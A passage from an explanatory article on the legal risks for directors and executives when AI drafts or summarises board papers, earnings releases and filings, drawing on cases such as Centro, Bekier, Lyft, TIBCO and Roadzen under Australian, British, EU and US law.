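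The directors argued that they had hired competent staff and a competent auditor and could rely on them. Middleton accepted that directors may delegate the drafting of accounts, and he didn't expect them to check every line for errors. But the law requires directors to approve the financial statements, so each director had to read them, understand them and compare them with what he already knew. A director who did this would have asked why the accounts showed so little short-term debt.

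The directors also argued that the papers were too long. The information about Centro Retail's debt was on two pages of a board pack of more than 1,180 pages, and the executive summary of the business plan left it out. Middleton replied that a board can control the information it receives. He accepted that the volume of papers might excuse directors who didn't properly read less significant documents, but not those who didn't properly read the financial statements. The duty is therefore probably less strict for a paper on a warehouse than for the annual accounts.

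The regular funding report gave the average maturity of Centro Properties' loans as between 3 and 4.7 years. An accounting expert thought readers would take this to mean that the group had no immediate problem with short-term debt. But a group with two equal loans, one due in six months and the other in eight years, has an average maturity of 4.25 years and still has to repay half its debt within six months. If an AI-generated board summary had included only the average, the figure would have been correct but the summary would have hidden the problem.

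Fifteen years later, non-executive directors of the casino operator Star Entertainment succeeded with a similar defence. In *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), Justice Michael Lee held that the chief executive and the general counsel had breached their duties by failing to tell the board about serious risks. He dismissed the claims against the non-executive directors, who were entitled to rely on those two executives to raise them. Some of the information about the risks had been in the board packs, but in appendices or understated form, according to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*.

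The non-executives' win gives other boards little reassurance, because it depended partly on how ASIC had framed its case. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* (2026), Lee warned that clearing them did not mean endorsing how the board had worked.

### Britain: independent judgment

The most relevant parts of Britain's Companies Act 2006 are section 173, which requires directors to exercise independent judgment, and section 174, which requires the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in the same role. Directors with more knowledge or experience must meet a higher standard under section 174, so a former finance chief on the audit committee should notice more in a set of accounts than a colleague from marketing.

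The Act has no general protection like Delaware's section 141(e), so a court would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the paper or the summary in the circumstances. Directors can take advice and still exercise independent judgment, provided they make the decision themselves. In *Madoff Securities v Raven* (2013), an English judge said directors would be in breach if they let a dominant colleague bamboozle or manipulate them into abandoning their responsibilities. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, thinks AI can have the same effect on directors because it sounds so confident. In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he compares the confidence and clarity of AI's language with those of "the most accomplished of fraudsters".

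### What the courts have yet to decide

Directors' existing duties apply when they use AI. Delaware and Australia require directors to be human, and Bell finds no power in Australia's Corporations Act for a board to delegate its decisions to an AI system.

No court seems to have decided whether a director breaches those duties by relying on an AI summary that turns out to be wrong. *Bekier* is the first Australian judgment to discuss directors' use of AI, but Lee's remarks were general observations and the case didn't depend on them. The law firm Maddocks found no specific legal rules on summaries that invent or omit something (*The unread board pack*, 2026).

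It is also unclear how far Australian directors can rely on a management paper that AI helped to write. The law presumes relying on an employee is reasonable if the director believes, on reasonable grounds, that the employee is reliable and competent, and has made an independent assessment of the information. Bell suggests competence may now have to include using AI responsibly. He also asks how a director can independently assess an answer when nobody can see the data or reasoning behind it. This objection is strong for an AI recommendation but weaker for a revenue figure, which anyone with access to the accounts can check without knowing how the model works.

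In *Ownership and Trust*, Langenbucher (2025) proposes a framework for courts reviewing board decisions made with the help of AI. She assumes that the law treats decisions by board members differently from those by officers and employees. If courts agree, a summary that is good enough for a manager may be inadequate for a director.

### Should directors use AI to read the pack?

The average board pack is 220 pages, up 27% since 2019, according to Board Intelligence. The company sells software for writing shorter packs, so it benefits from complaints about their length, but directors have been complaining for years. At two minutes a page, 220 pages take more than seven hours to read. Lee compared the modern pack to "an electronic publishing project", according to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *AI and board reporting*. He described directors reading what looks central, scanning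 what seems material and assuming that somebody would have highlighted anything alarming.

The case for AI is therefore stronger when directors would otherwise skim the papers than when they would read them carefully. A model can go through all 220 pages, including the appendices. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) suggests using AI to find anomalies in financial reports, look up what an earlier board decided about a similar acquisition, and prepare questions for management. Goodwin adds that directors who can search the material themselves depend less on how management presents it.

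The case against AI summaries is that they can make directors feel informed about matters they haven't examined. Likierman worries about a director who reads summaries of ten agenda items in an hour and then can't spot a flawed assumption in any of them. Lee thought management should supply papers that directors can digest without AI. Bell raises the possibility that managers will write even longer papers if they expect AI to condense them.

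Centro's two pages out of 1,180 support arguments both for and against directors using AI to read board papers. A model might well have exposed the error if asked to list every loan due within a year and compare the total with the balance sheet, but if asked only to summarise the business plan, it might have followed the executive summary, which didn't mention the debt. Directors will probably get more from AI if they first read the papers they must decide on, then use it to look for contradictions and missing information. If they don't have time to read those papers, the board should ask management for shorter ones.

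### The guidance of 2026 and where it conflicts

The law firm Goodwin tells boards to choose approved tools with contractual confidentiality, ban personal accounts and consumer chatbots for board work, and have people check AI output before it enters the record. Bolton (2026) reports in *Using AI on board papers* that the Australian Institute of Company Directors similarly tells directors not to substitute AI summaries for their own review. Bolton also reports that the telecoms company Telstra built a secure AI tool for its board and required directors to complete training before using it.

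Bell suggests that management tell the board whether it used AI in a paper, how it obtained and verified the output, and whether it considers the result reliable. Sharry and colleagues want directors to disclose their own use as well. In the warehouse case, a note from management reading "regional growth rates drafted by AI, not checked against billing records" would have given directors reason to question those rates.

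The main disagreement is over whether directors may one day have to use AI. Valeska Bloch, a partner at the law firm Allens, told Bolton that the duty to act on an informed basis may come to require AI in some situations, if it materially improves the analysis available. Patrick O'Malley, a law professor whom Bell quotes, goes further and expects courts to ask whether a board used every generative AI tool that could have added value. Bell thinks a duty to consult the whole "universe" of digital information may be too prescriptive, because boards often have to decide quickly. He would have directors ask whether they have enough reliable information. His test is more workable, because almost any decision would look under-researched if directors were expected to consult everything a machine could have found.

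Lawyers also read *Bekier* differently. Sharry and colleagues, of Clayton Utz, conclude that AI can be a valuable tool if boards control it. Maddocks sees "no clear pathway" for directors to use AI in carrying out their duties. The firms differ mostly in emphasis, since both tell directors to read the papers and boards to adopt a policy. Maddocks suggests that Lee's caution partly reflects how poorly current models reason. That limitation is a weak basis for a lasting rule because models are improving quickly, and directors' duty would still be personal even if a model's summaries were perfect.

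Deciding which records to keep is harder. Board Intelligence says a court would look for evidence of what directors asked and which alternatives they considered, and a log of a director's questions could provide that evidence. Goodwin warns that companies may have to hand over the same log in a lawsuit, and recommends deleting AI records on a fixed schedule and keeping the approved minutes as the only official account of a meeting.

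### How an internal error gets out

The investor relations team often starts the earnings script from the board deck, because the finance chief has already approved its figures. The 8% could then go straight from a paper meant only to support one decision into a statement to investors about strong demand in Asia.

Lenders may receive the figures even sooner. If the manufacturer borrows to build the warehouse, the bank will probably ask for the forecast the board approved. Executives can be personally penalised over false information given to a bank. When Star's bank asked whether customers were using certain payment cards to fund gambling, Star replied with an inaccurate, incomplete and misleading email. Harry Theodore, an executive who also served as finance chief, failed to stop the email. The court fined him A$60,000 and banned him from managing companies for nine months. That case involved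 lies, so an innocent copying error would be less serious, but the bank would still have lent on a false forecast.

Auditors use internal forecasts to test whether assets are worth what the balance sheet shows. If the warehouse's value depends on sales of $58.8 million, the invented growth rate can delay a write-down, which affects the accounts themselves. A buyer may also base its offer on internal figures, as Vista did.

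Lawsuits can expose internal papers. According to Delaware Litigation, a legal blog, recent changes to Delaware law mostly limit shareholders inspecting a company's records to board-level documents. This makes board papers and minutes especially important evidence of what directors knew. Companies also reuse minutes in public documents. Strine (2024), a former chief justice of Delaware, advises companies to use approved minutes when drafting proxy statements, the documents that ask shareholders to vote. If the minutes repeat a wrong figure, the proxy statement may too.

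Chat logs could be even more revealing. Suppose a director types "is the 8% growth in Asia plausible?" the night before the vote, gets a doubtful answer and says nothing at the meeting. The log would show that the director had reason to ask questions. Bell expects directors' use of AI to produce "a new avalanche of discovery", meaning documents that each side must hand over before a trial.

Someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice may not be able to keep the conversation private. Goodwin describes two American rulings from February 2026. One court refused to protect documents that a criminal defendant had made with a public AI tool. Another court protected the AI queries of a woman who was representing herself. Neither case involved a company director.

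### Correcting a paper the board has relied on

On October 5, 2014, about a week after TIBCO signed the deal, a Goldman employee noticed the double count while reviewing a draft of the proxy statement. The board met with Goldman, which explained how the error had affected its analysis and confirmed that it still considered $24 a share fair, according to Potter Anderson's *In re TIBCO Software Inc. S'holders Litig*.

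A shareholder still sued over what the directors did once they knew about the error, though he didn't object to how they had run the sale, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re TIBCO Software Inc. Stockholders Litigation*. The court refused to stop the merger, and over 96% of the shareholders who voted approved it. In 2015, however, the court allowed a claim that Goldman had aided a breach of duty by the board to continue.

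A board that learns of an error has to take as much care over the correction as over the original decision, and it needs advice from someone who did not make the mistake. TIBCO's directors asked Goldman whether Goldman's own error mattered, and an adviser in that position has an obvious reason to say no.

At the manufacturer, whoever finds the invented 8% should tell the finance chief and the company secretary straight away. Finance then gets the right figure from the billing records and has to find every document that used the wrong one by following the calculation forward from the October report through the budget and the business case. A search for "8%" would miss the board paper, which contains only the $58.8 million forecast.

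The company secretary should send the directors a corrected paper that shows the old and new figures side by side and explains how the error happened. The original should stay in the archive, since it shows what the directors knew when they voted. The minutes of that meeting should also stay unchanged, and the correction should go in the minutes of the next one. The company should keep the prompts and drafts behind the wrong figure too. Goodwin warns that deleting records just after bad news can lead to claims that a company destroyed evidence.

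The board then has to decide again, starting from the current position. Suppose the company has already spent $2 million on the warehouse, finishing it will cost another $4 million, and cancelling would cost $500,000. Finishing makes sense only if the completed warehouse is worth more than $3.5 million to the company. The $2 million doesn't affect the choice because it has been spent either way. The directors may reasonably decide to carry on, but the minutes should show that they based the decision on 3% growth.

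Finally, the company has to tell anyone outside who received the wrong forecast, such as the bank or the auditor. If the 8% figure has already appeared in an earnings script or a press release, the lawyers need to know the same day.

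## When the error reaches an earnings call, press release or filing

Investors begin trading on an earnings release within seconds, so by the time a company corrects a wrong figure, people may already be losing money on it. The manufacturer's directors, by contrast, would have months to find the invented 8% before the warehouse was finished.

### Lyft's extra zero

On February 13, 2024, Lyft published its results for the fourth quarter of 2023 and mistakenly forecast that its adjusted profit margin would widen by about 500 basis points in 2024, instead of 50. The shares rose 67% in after-hours trading, Mufarech (2024) reported that night in *Lyft’s monumental ‘clerical error’ in a press release sent its shares soaring*. Most of the times and prices below come from *Northern District Of California Grants Motion To Dismiss Securities Fraud Claim* (2025), a summary of the later court case by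 the law firm A&O Shearman.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:05 p.m. | Lyft publishes the release |
| 4:30 p.m. | The shares trade at $17.95 |
| 4:47 p.m. | The finance chief, Erin Brewer, gives the correct forecast on the earnings call, and the shares later trade at $12.92 |
| 6:02 p.m. | Lyft publishes a corrected release |
| 8:00 p.m. | The shares are roughly back where they started |

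Someone who bought at $17.95 and sold at $12.92 lost 28% within hours. The real results were good, though, and the shares rose 35% the next day.

Lyft called it a "clerical error", and its chief executive, David Risher, took the blame. A rough calculation would have exposed the mistake. Lyft measures this margin against gross bookings, the total value of the rides it sells. In the fourth quarter it had adjusted earnings of $66.6 million on bookings of $3.72 billion, a margin of 1.8%. Another 5 percentage points would have nearly quadrupled that margin. Basis points seem easy to get wrong, since CFO Dive, reporting the correction, gave 50 of them as ".05%" instead of 0.5%.

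Shareholders sued Lyft three weeks later. The complaint, which Rosen Law Firm (2024) published, covers only people who bought between 4:05 and 4:51 p.m. The shareholders said Lyft had been careless, according to Claims Journal (2024), but carelessness alone isn't enough to win a fraud case of this kind.

In January 2025, Judge Trina Thompson dismissed the case but let the shareholders amend their complaint. She held that the margin figure was a forecast, which American law protects, and that the complaint didn't show the required state of mind. She also found nothing to suggest that 42 minutes was too long to take to correct the error. A&O Shearman notes that she cited an earlier case in which six weeks had been quick enough.

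### The same figure in different documents

Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud, is the main American rule on false statements to investors. It applies to anything a company tells the market, in speech or writing. Whether other rules also apply depends on where the figure appears, as the table shows for private lawsuits.

| Where the wrong figure appears | Main grounds for a claim | State of mind |
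|---|---|---|
| Answer on an earnings call | Rule 10b-5 | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Earnings release on Form 8-K | Rule 10b-5 | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Quarterly report, Form 10-Q | Rule 10b-5, and Section 18 for some parts | Knowledge or recklessness under Rule 10b-5; under Section 18, the defendant must prove good faith |
| Annual report, Form 10-K | Rule 10b-5 and Section 18 | The same as for Form 10-Q |
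| Registration statement for new shares | Section 11, and Rule 10b-5 if there was fraud | None for the company under Section 11 |

For forecasts on a call or in a release, the investor usually has to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

A company normally "furnishes" its earnings release to the SEC on Form 8-K instead of "filing" it, so the release isn't subject to Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, which covers false statements in filed documents. Investors see the numbers first in this release, which is also the document with the fewest compulsory checks. In its proposal on half-yearly reports, the SEC points out that an outside accountant doesn't have to review the release, and that the company doesn't have to tag its figures or attach the executives' certifications.

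The company doesn't have to furnish the call's contents to the SEC if it holds the call within 48 hours of the release, announces it in advance and opens it to the public. Regulation G, which covers adjusted measures, applies to both the call and the release. A company that gives an adjusted margin of 13.8% must also give the comparable statutory margin and explain the difference.

Under Section 18, defendants escape liability by proving that they acted in good faith and did not know the statement was false. Investors seldom use the section because they must also show that they relied on the filed document itself. The financial statements and management's discussion in a 10-Q are exempt from it. Mondaq, a site that carries articles by law firms, therefore overstates the risk when it refers to "Section 18 strict liability".

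Section 11 of the Securities Act is much closer to strict liability. It covers registration statements, the documents a company files to sell securities to the public. If one contains a material error, the company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. Directors, underwriters and the executives who sign can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement. A finance chief who had approved a model's draft without comparing it with the accounts would find that difficult to show.

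Suppose the manufacturer sells 5 million new shares at $40 under a registration statement with a wrong revenue figure, and the price is $38 when investors sue. They can claim up to $10 million, minus any part of the drop that the company proves had another cause. They don't normally have to show that they read the document, but they must trace their shares to that registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Buyers often can't do this once old and new shares have mixed in the market.

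An error in a 10-Q can become part of a registration statement without anyone copying it. Large companies often sell securities using a short-form registration statement that incorporates their periodic reports by reference, which makes those reports legally part of the statement. Furnished earnings releases are not incorporated unless the company chooses to include them.

### The safe harbour for forecasts

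Congress created the safe harbour in 1995 so that companies could publish forecasts without being sued whenever one turned out wrong. It protects a forward-looking statement if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could change the outcome. It also protects the statement if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false, so recklessness isn't enough. On an earnings call, the company can refer listeners to a written list of risks, which is why calls start with a disclaimer.

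The safe harbour doesn't cover forecasts in financial statements prepared under accounting rules, in initial public offerings or in tender offers (public bids to buy shares from their holders). It also excludes issuers of penny stocks and companies that have recently broken certain securities laws. It applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring a case.

The safe harbour doesn't protect statements about past facts either. If the manufacturer's chief executive reads out "we expect Asia-Pacific sales to grow 8% next year", the safe harbour probably applies, even if a model made up the 8%. It doesn't cover "Asia-Pacific sales grew 8% last quarter". In *Quality Systems* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that combining a claim about the past with a forecast doesn't protect the claim, so the first half of "sales grew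 8%, and we expect that to continue" would still be unprotected.

The Lyft ruling shows how broadly the protection can apply. Lyft's warnings covered risks such as the economy and Covid-19, which could make a sincere forecast wrong. They didn't cover the risk that Lyft would publish a figure different from its actual forecast. Thompson held that the complaint hadn't identified a concrete claim about the present, though a buyer of the stock could reasonably object that Lyft's expectation on February 13 was a present fact and that the release misstated it. On her reading, a company would probably face less liability if a model added a zero to a forecast than if the model misstated last quarter's growth by a few tenths of a point.

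### One wrong figure under Rule 10b-5

Suppose a model drafted the sentence "Asia-Pacific sales rose 8%" in the manufacturer's earnings release, and nobody checked it. The billing records show a 3% rise. A shareholder who sues under Rule 10b-5 has to prove several things.

The billing records prove that the statement was false. Under the Supreme Court's *Janus* decision (2011), the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it. Here, that would be the company and probably the executive who approved the release. The model isn't a person, and its vendor had no authority over what the manufacturer published.

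Asia-Pacific sales are about $10 million a quarter, so the difference between 3% and 8% growth is about $0.5 million, or just over 0.1% of the quarter's revenue of $362.4 million. That is far below the 5% that many accountants use as a first test of whether an error is material.

In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, published in 1999, the SEC's staff warned against relying on a numerical threshold alone to decide whether an error is material. The bulletin is about financial statements, but courts also use it to judge materiality in fraud cases. Under the bulletin, a small error may be material if, for example, it hides a change in a trend, turns a loss into a profit or conceals a failure to meet analysts' expectations. It can also be material because it raises managers' pay, helps the company comply with a loan agreement or concerns a part of the business that investors consider important.

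The 8% would be hard to call material if Asia-Pacific were a minor export market that analysts ignored. But the same $0.5 million could well be material if the chief executive had spent a year telling investors that Asia would drive the company's growth, because 3% would suggest that the plan was failing.

**Somebody knew or was reckless.** Lawyers call this scienter, and many courts look for it in the executives who made or approved the statement, so a junior analyst's doubts may not be enough. If the finance chief had presented a board deck showing growth of 3% a week before the release, the deck would be strong evidence.

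**Investors relied on it.** Few shareholders read the regional paragraph of an earnings release. But since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts have presumed that people who buy shares in an efficient market rely on the price, which reflects public statements. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement didn't affect the price. It would argue that the 8% figure appeared beside revenue, profit and a new forecast, any of which could have moved the share price.

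**It caused a loss.** Say the shares rise from $40.00 to $41.20 after the release. A week later the company corrects the figure and also announces that it has lost a customer, and the shares fall to $39.60. If experts attribute $1.10 of the $1.60 fall to the correction, a shareholder who bought 1,000 shares at $41.20 and held them can claim about $1,100. A shareholder who sold before the correction normally can't claim for that fall, because they also sold at the inflated price.

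Federal law also caps damages using the stock's average price over the 90 days after the correction. If that average is $40.70, a shareholder who still owns the 1,000 shares can recover at most 50 cents a share, or $500. The cap gives shareholders less reason to sue over a short-lived error if the stock recovers quickly, as Lyft's did the next day.

### Is it reckless to skip the check?

The Supreme Court has not settled whether recklessness is enough under Rule 10b-5, but federal appeals courts accept it in some form. A common definition, from *Sundstrand* (1977), requires that the defendant departed extremely far from ordinary care and that the danger of misleading investors was either known to the defendant or too obvious to miss. The Ninth Circuit requires "deliberate recklessness", which is closer to intent. Under *Tellabs* (2007), a complaint must also allege facts that make a guilty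 state of mind at least as convincing as any innocent explanation.

Suppose the manufacturer's finance chief knows that the drafting tool has invented regional figures twice this year, and approves the release without asking whether anyone traced the 8%, a check that would have taken a few minutes. A shareholder could argue that the finance chief knew of the danger, because the tool had failed in the same way before. In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), the appeals court in New York said that failing to check information one has a duty to monitor can support a claim of recklessness. A company policy requiring staff to verify all AI output would help the shareholder, because it shows that the company understood the risk.

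The defence would answer that knowing a tool sometimes errs is different from knowing that this number was wrong. All sources of figures sometimes err, including accountants, and courts have repeatedly refused to treat carelessness or weak controls as fraud. The finance chief had little to gain, because anyone with the billing records could expose the mistake. Executives can't check everything themselves, and if the finance chief believed the planning team had checked the release's figures against the source records, the innocent explanation is more convincing.

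Error rates can support either side of a dispute over whether publishing unchecked figures was an extreme risk. If the tool gets one figure in 100 wrong, any single figure is 99% likely to be right, which does not seem like an extreme risk. But a release with 40 unchecked figures has about a one-in-three chance of containing an error. An executive who knew the error rate and published such a release every quarter without a review would be accepting that investors would almost certainly get a wrong number eventually.

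One skipped check on a busy evening looks like negligence, and the Lyft ruling suggests that courts won't infer anything worse from the size of a mistake alone. An investor's claim is much stronger if executives ignored specific warnings or switched off a review to save time. It is strongest if they learned of the error and repeated it, because the investor can then argue that they knew the statement was wrong.

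### Disclosure controls and signatures

The SEC can bring cases that private investors would lose. It doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on a statement or lost money, and for some violations it only has to show negligence. In 2023, the technology services company DXC paid $8 million to settle SEC charges that it had negligently put ordinary expenses in a category it excluded from adjusted earnings. The SEC also faulted DXC for having no adequate procedure for deciding what belonged in that category. An AI model that labels a routine cost "restructuring" could lead to the same misstatement.

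The DXC case rested partly on the requirement that companies have disclosure controls. These are the procedures that get information to the people who decide what to disclose, in time for them to use it. They cover everything in a company's SEC reports, including the text, so they are broader than the financial controls under Section 404.

A company can break the rule on disclosure controls without intending to mislead anyone. In 2021, First American, a property insurance and services company, paid $487,616 to settle charges about its disclosure controls. The executives responsible for its press statement and Form 8-K about a security flaw didn't know that the company's security staff had found the flaw months earlier. If a manufacturer's analysts know that its AI drafting tool invents regional figures, and nobody tells the people who approve the release, the manufacturer has a similar gap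 in its controls.

The chief executive and chief financial officer sign two certifications under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act for every 10-Q and 10-K. In the first, required by Section 302, they certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the disclosure controls. The second, required by Section 906, carries criminal penalties. An executive who signs it knowing that the report doesn't meet the section's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the violation is wilful.

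The words "to their knowledge" protect an executive who believed a model's error in good faith. They give less protection to one who signed without a review, because the Section 302 certificate also contains statements about the controls. Neither certificate covers the earnings release or the call, so an executive can give investors a wrong figure on the call and certify the correct one in the 10-Q two weeks later.

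### Correcting the figure

A company that finds a wrong figure in its release should correct it publicly and everywhere at once. If the investor relations team tells an analyst who calls that an 8% figure in the release should be 3%, and the difference is material, the company breaks Regulation FD, which bans companies from giving important information to selected investors or analysts first. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company must tell everyone promptly, which means within 24 hours or by the start of the next trading day in New York, whichever is later.

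Lyft corrected the error publicly on the call but took another 75 minutes to replace the release. Until then, people and software reading only the release still saw 500 basis points. A company should also correct the slides, the script on its website and the Form 8-K, and it can ask the exchange to halt trading while it does so.

It is not entirely clear whether the law requires a correction. Many courts recognise a duty to correct a statement that was false when the company made it, but Thompson treated the question as open. A company has little reason to test the question by staying silent after it discovers an error, because silence gives investors evidence they would otherwise lack that the company knew of the error.

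Errors in the financial statements need a more formal remedy. If the company concludes that investors should no longer rely on statements it has published, it must announce this on Form 8-K within four business days. It then restates them, which is called a "Big R" restatement. A "little r" restatement is used when the error was too small to matter in its own year, but leaving it in place or correcting it all at once would distort the current year. The company corrects the old figures the next time it publishes them.

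A restatement can also reduce executives' pay. Since late 2023, companies on the main American exchanges have had to maintain a policy for recovering bonuses that executives earned on figures the company later restated. The policy covers the three financial years before either kind of restatement, whether or not the executive did anything wrong.

Suppose the finance chief earns a bonus of $10,000 for every $1 million of operating income above $180 million. The company reports $200 million and pays $200,000. If it later restates the income to $194 million, the bonus should have been $140,000, and the company must recover the other $60,000. An older law, Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley, lets the SEC take back more from the chief executive and finance chief, including profits on share sales, but only if misconduct caused the restatement.

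Restatement and clawback rules apply to errors in the financial statements, regardless of how the share price reacts. An error like Lyft's can move the shares by 67% without triggering a restatement or a clawback, because a forecast in a press release isn't part of those statements. If a model puts a loan on the wrong line of the balance sheet, the error may trigger both, even if the market barely reacts.

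### American rules under review in 2026

The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposal would make the earnings release more important. A company that chose the new half-yearly report could still announce results every quarter, and most might. After Britain stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014, fewer than 10% of companies had stopped issuing them by the end of 2015, according to a study that the SEC cites.

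For the first and third quarters, though, no 10-Q would follow the release. A large company that publishes a wrong first-quarter figure in late April now has until about May 10 to file a report that an accountant has reviewed. Under the proposal, the next reviewed report wouldn't be due until about August 9. The problem would be worse for the third quarter, because the SEC isn't proposing that companies show the second half of the year separately in their annual reports. The manufacturer's $362.4 million might appear in its release and never on its own in a filed document.

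According to Mondaq, the SEC has asked whether companies that report half-yearly should have to file their earnings releases instead of furnishing them. Filing them would bring them under Section 18, although a defendant could still plead good faith. The Wharton professors quoted in Knowledge at Wharton think the SEC's proposal on half-yearly reporting overstates the benefits of less frequent reporting and understates the harms.

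Other proposals from May 2026 would let many more newly public companies use short-form registration statements, so more errors in periodic reports could carry over into documents covered by Section 11. In November the SEC proposed shorter disclosures on executive pay, but the current rules remain in force for now, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

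### Britain, the European Union and Australia

British investors who sue over a results announcement face a test much like the one under Rule 10b-5. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, the company is liable only if one of its senior managers knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and the investor reasonably relied on it. Liability for a prospectus doesn't require intent, but those responsible can defend themselves by showing that they reasonably believed the statement. Since January 2026, however, investors have had to prove knowledge or recklessness for certain forecasts labelled as such in a prospectus.

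The British regulator can act against a company over a misleading announcement more easily than investors can. Companies must take reasonable care that their announcements aren't misleading, and the market abuse rules cover people who ought to have known that information was false. In 2017 the Financial Conduct Authority required the supermarket chain Tesco to compensate investors, at an estimated cost of £85 million, for a trading update that overstated profits. It didn't suggest that Tesco's board had known about the overstatement. A company that publishes unchecked AI figures would find it hard to show that it took reasonable care.

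The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation uses the same "ought to have known" standard, but each country sets its own rules on compensation. In Germany, a company that publishes false inside information must pay investors unless it proves that it didn't know and wasn't grossly negligent. A company that skipped a check would therefore have to prove that this wasn't gross negligence, which is easier to establish than recklessness as American courts define it.

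Australia has the strictest rule. Its ban on misleading conduct in connection with shares doesn't require intent or even carelessness, so an honest executive who reads out a model's wrong growth rate can put the company in breach. A forecast counts as misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for it. Lyft had no grounds for its forecast of 500 basis points, so the argument that won in California would probably have failed in Australia. Parliament softened a related rule in 2021, so investors who sue over a company's failure to disclose something must now prove knowledge, recklessness or negligence, even if they present the failure as misleading conduct.

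### An unnamed company's earnings call

Akin Gump's article on AI and directors' duties opens with an apparent case of AI misleading investors. Staff at a mid-sized listed company use AI to draft the chief executive's answers for an earnings call. One answer misdescribes how far the company complies with new SEC disclosure requirements. Analysts and regulators notice, the share price dips and an inquiry follows.

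The article's story shouldn't count as a confirmed case. The article names no company, gives no date and cites no source for it, although it footnotes much else. The law firm may have disguised a client's experience or made up an example. The article then says such incidents "are legion", which an unsourced anecdote can't establish. Even if the story is true, the model got a legal position wrong rather than inventing a financial figure.

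It would be difficult for anyone outside the company to confirm that AI caused an error. A company that corrects a figure doesn't normally have to explain how the mistake arose, and "clerical error" could describe a typing mistake or a model's output that nobody checked. The study of 307 AI incidents also suggests that few companies would volunteer the cause in a filing.

### Roadzen and the wrong estimate

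A company that publishes correct figures can still be hurt by errors in someone else's AI-generated article. Roadzen, which sells technology for car insurance, reported quarterly revenue of $10.9 million, about 4% below the $11.4 million analysts had expected. The investment website The Motley Fool then published an article by its AI system, JesterAI, that put the estimate at more than $21 million, which made Roadzen appear to have missed by over half. Its shares fell 10.2% that day, according to Quartz's *This insurance company's stock tumbled after an AI-generated article reported inaccurate data*.

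The article came out on a Thursday. The Motley Fool corrected it on Friday, and Roadzen issued a statement on Monday. By that afternoon, Roadzen's shares were up 11.5%, which would have almost exactly offset Thursday's fall if the price had stayed flat on Friday. The timing suggests that the article caused much of the fall, but Roadzen really had missed its estimate, and some of Thursday's sellers may have been reacting to that.

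Quartz doesn't explain where the $21 million came from. JesterAI may have invented it or copied an estimate for another period or company. Either way, Roadzen's own tie-out couldn't have caught the error, because every figure in Roadzen's results was right and the error was in the number investors compared them with.

American companies generally aren't liable for what outsiders write about them, unless they helped write it or adopted it, for example by sending the article to shareholders. They also have no general duty to correct it. Shareholders who sold on the false estimate would have to sue the publisher, and under Rule 10b-5 they would again need to show knowledge or recklessness. The Motley Fool states that it "takes ultimate responsibility" for what JesterAI produces, but that editorial promise doesn't give investors a right to compensation.

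A company can make such mistakes less likely, or at least get them corrected sooner. It can put the period, unit and accounting basis beside each main figure, so software is less likely to separate them. Its investor relations team can read the first automated summaries within minutes of the release and have a contact at each large publisher. Speed matters because other sites republish these articles. Nasdaq's website removed its copy of the Roadzen story, but AOL's was still online when Quartz reported on it, days after the shares fell.
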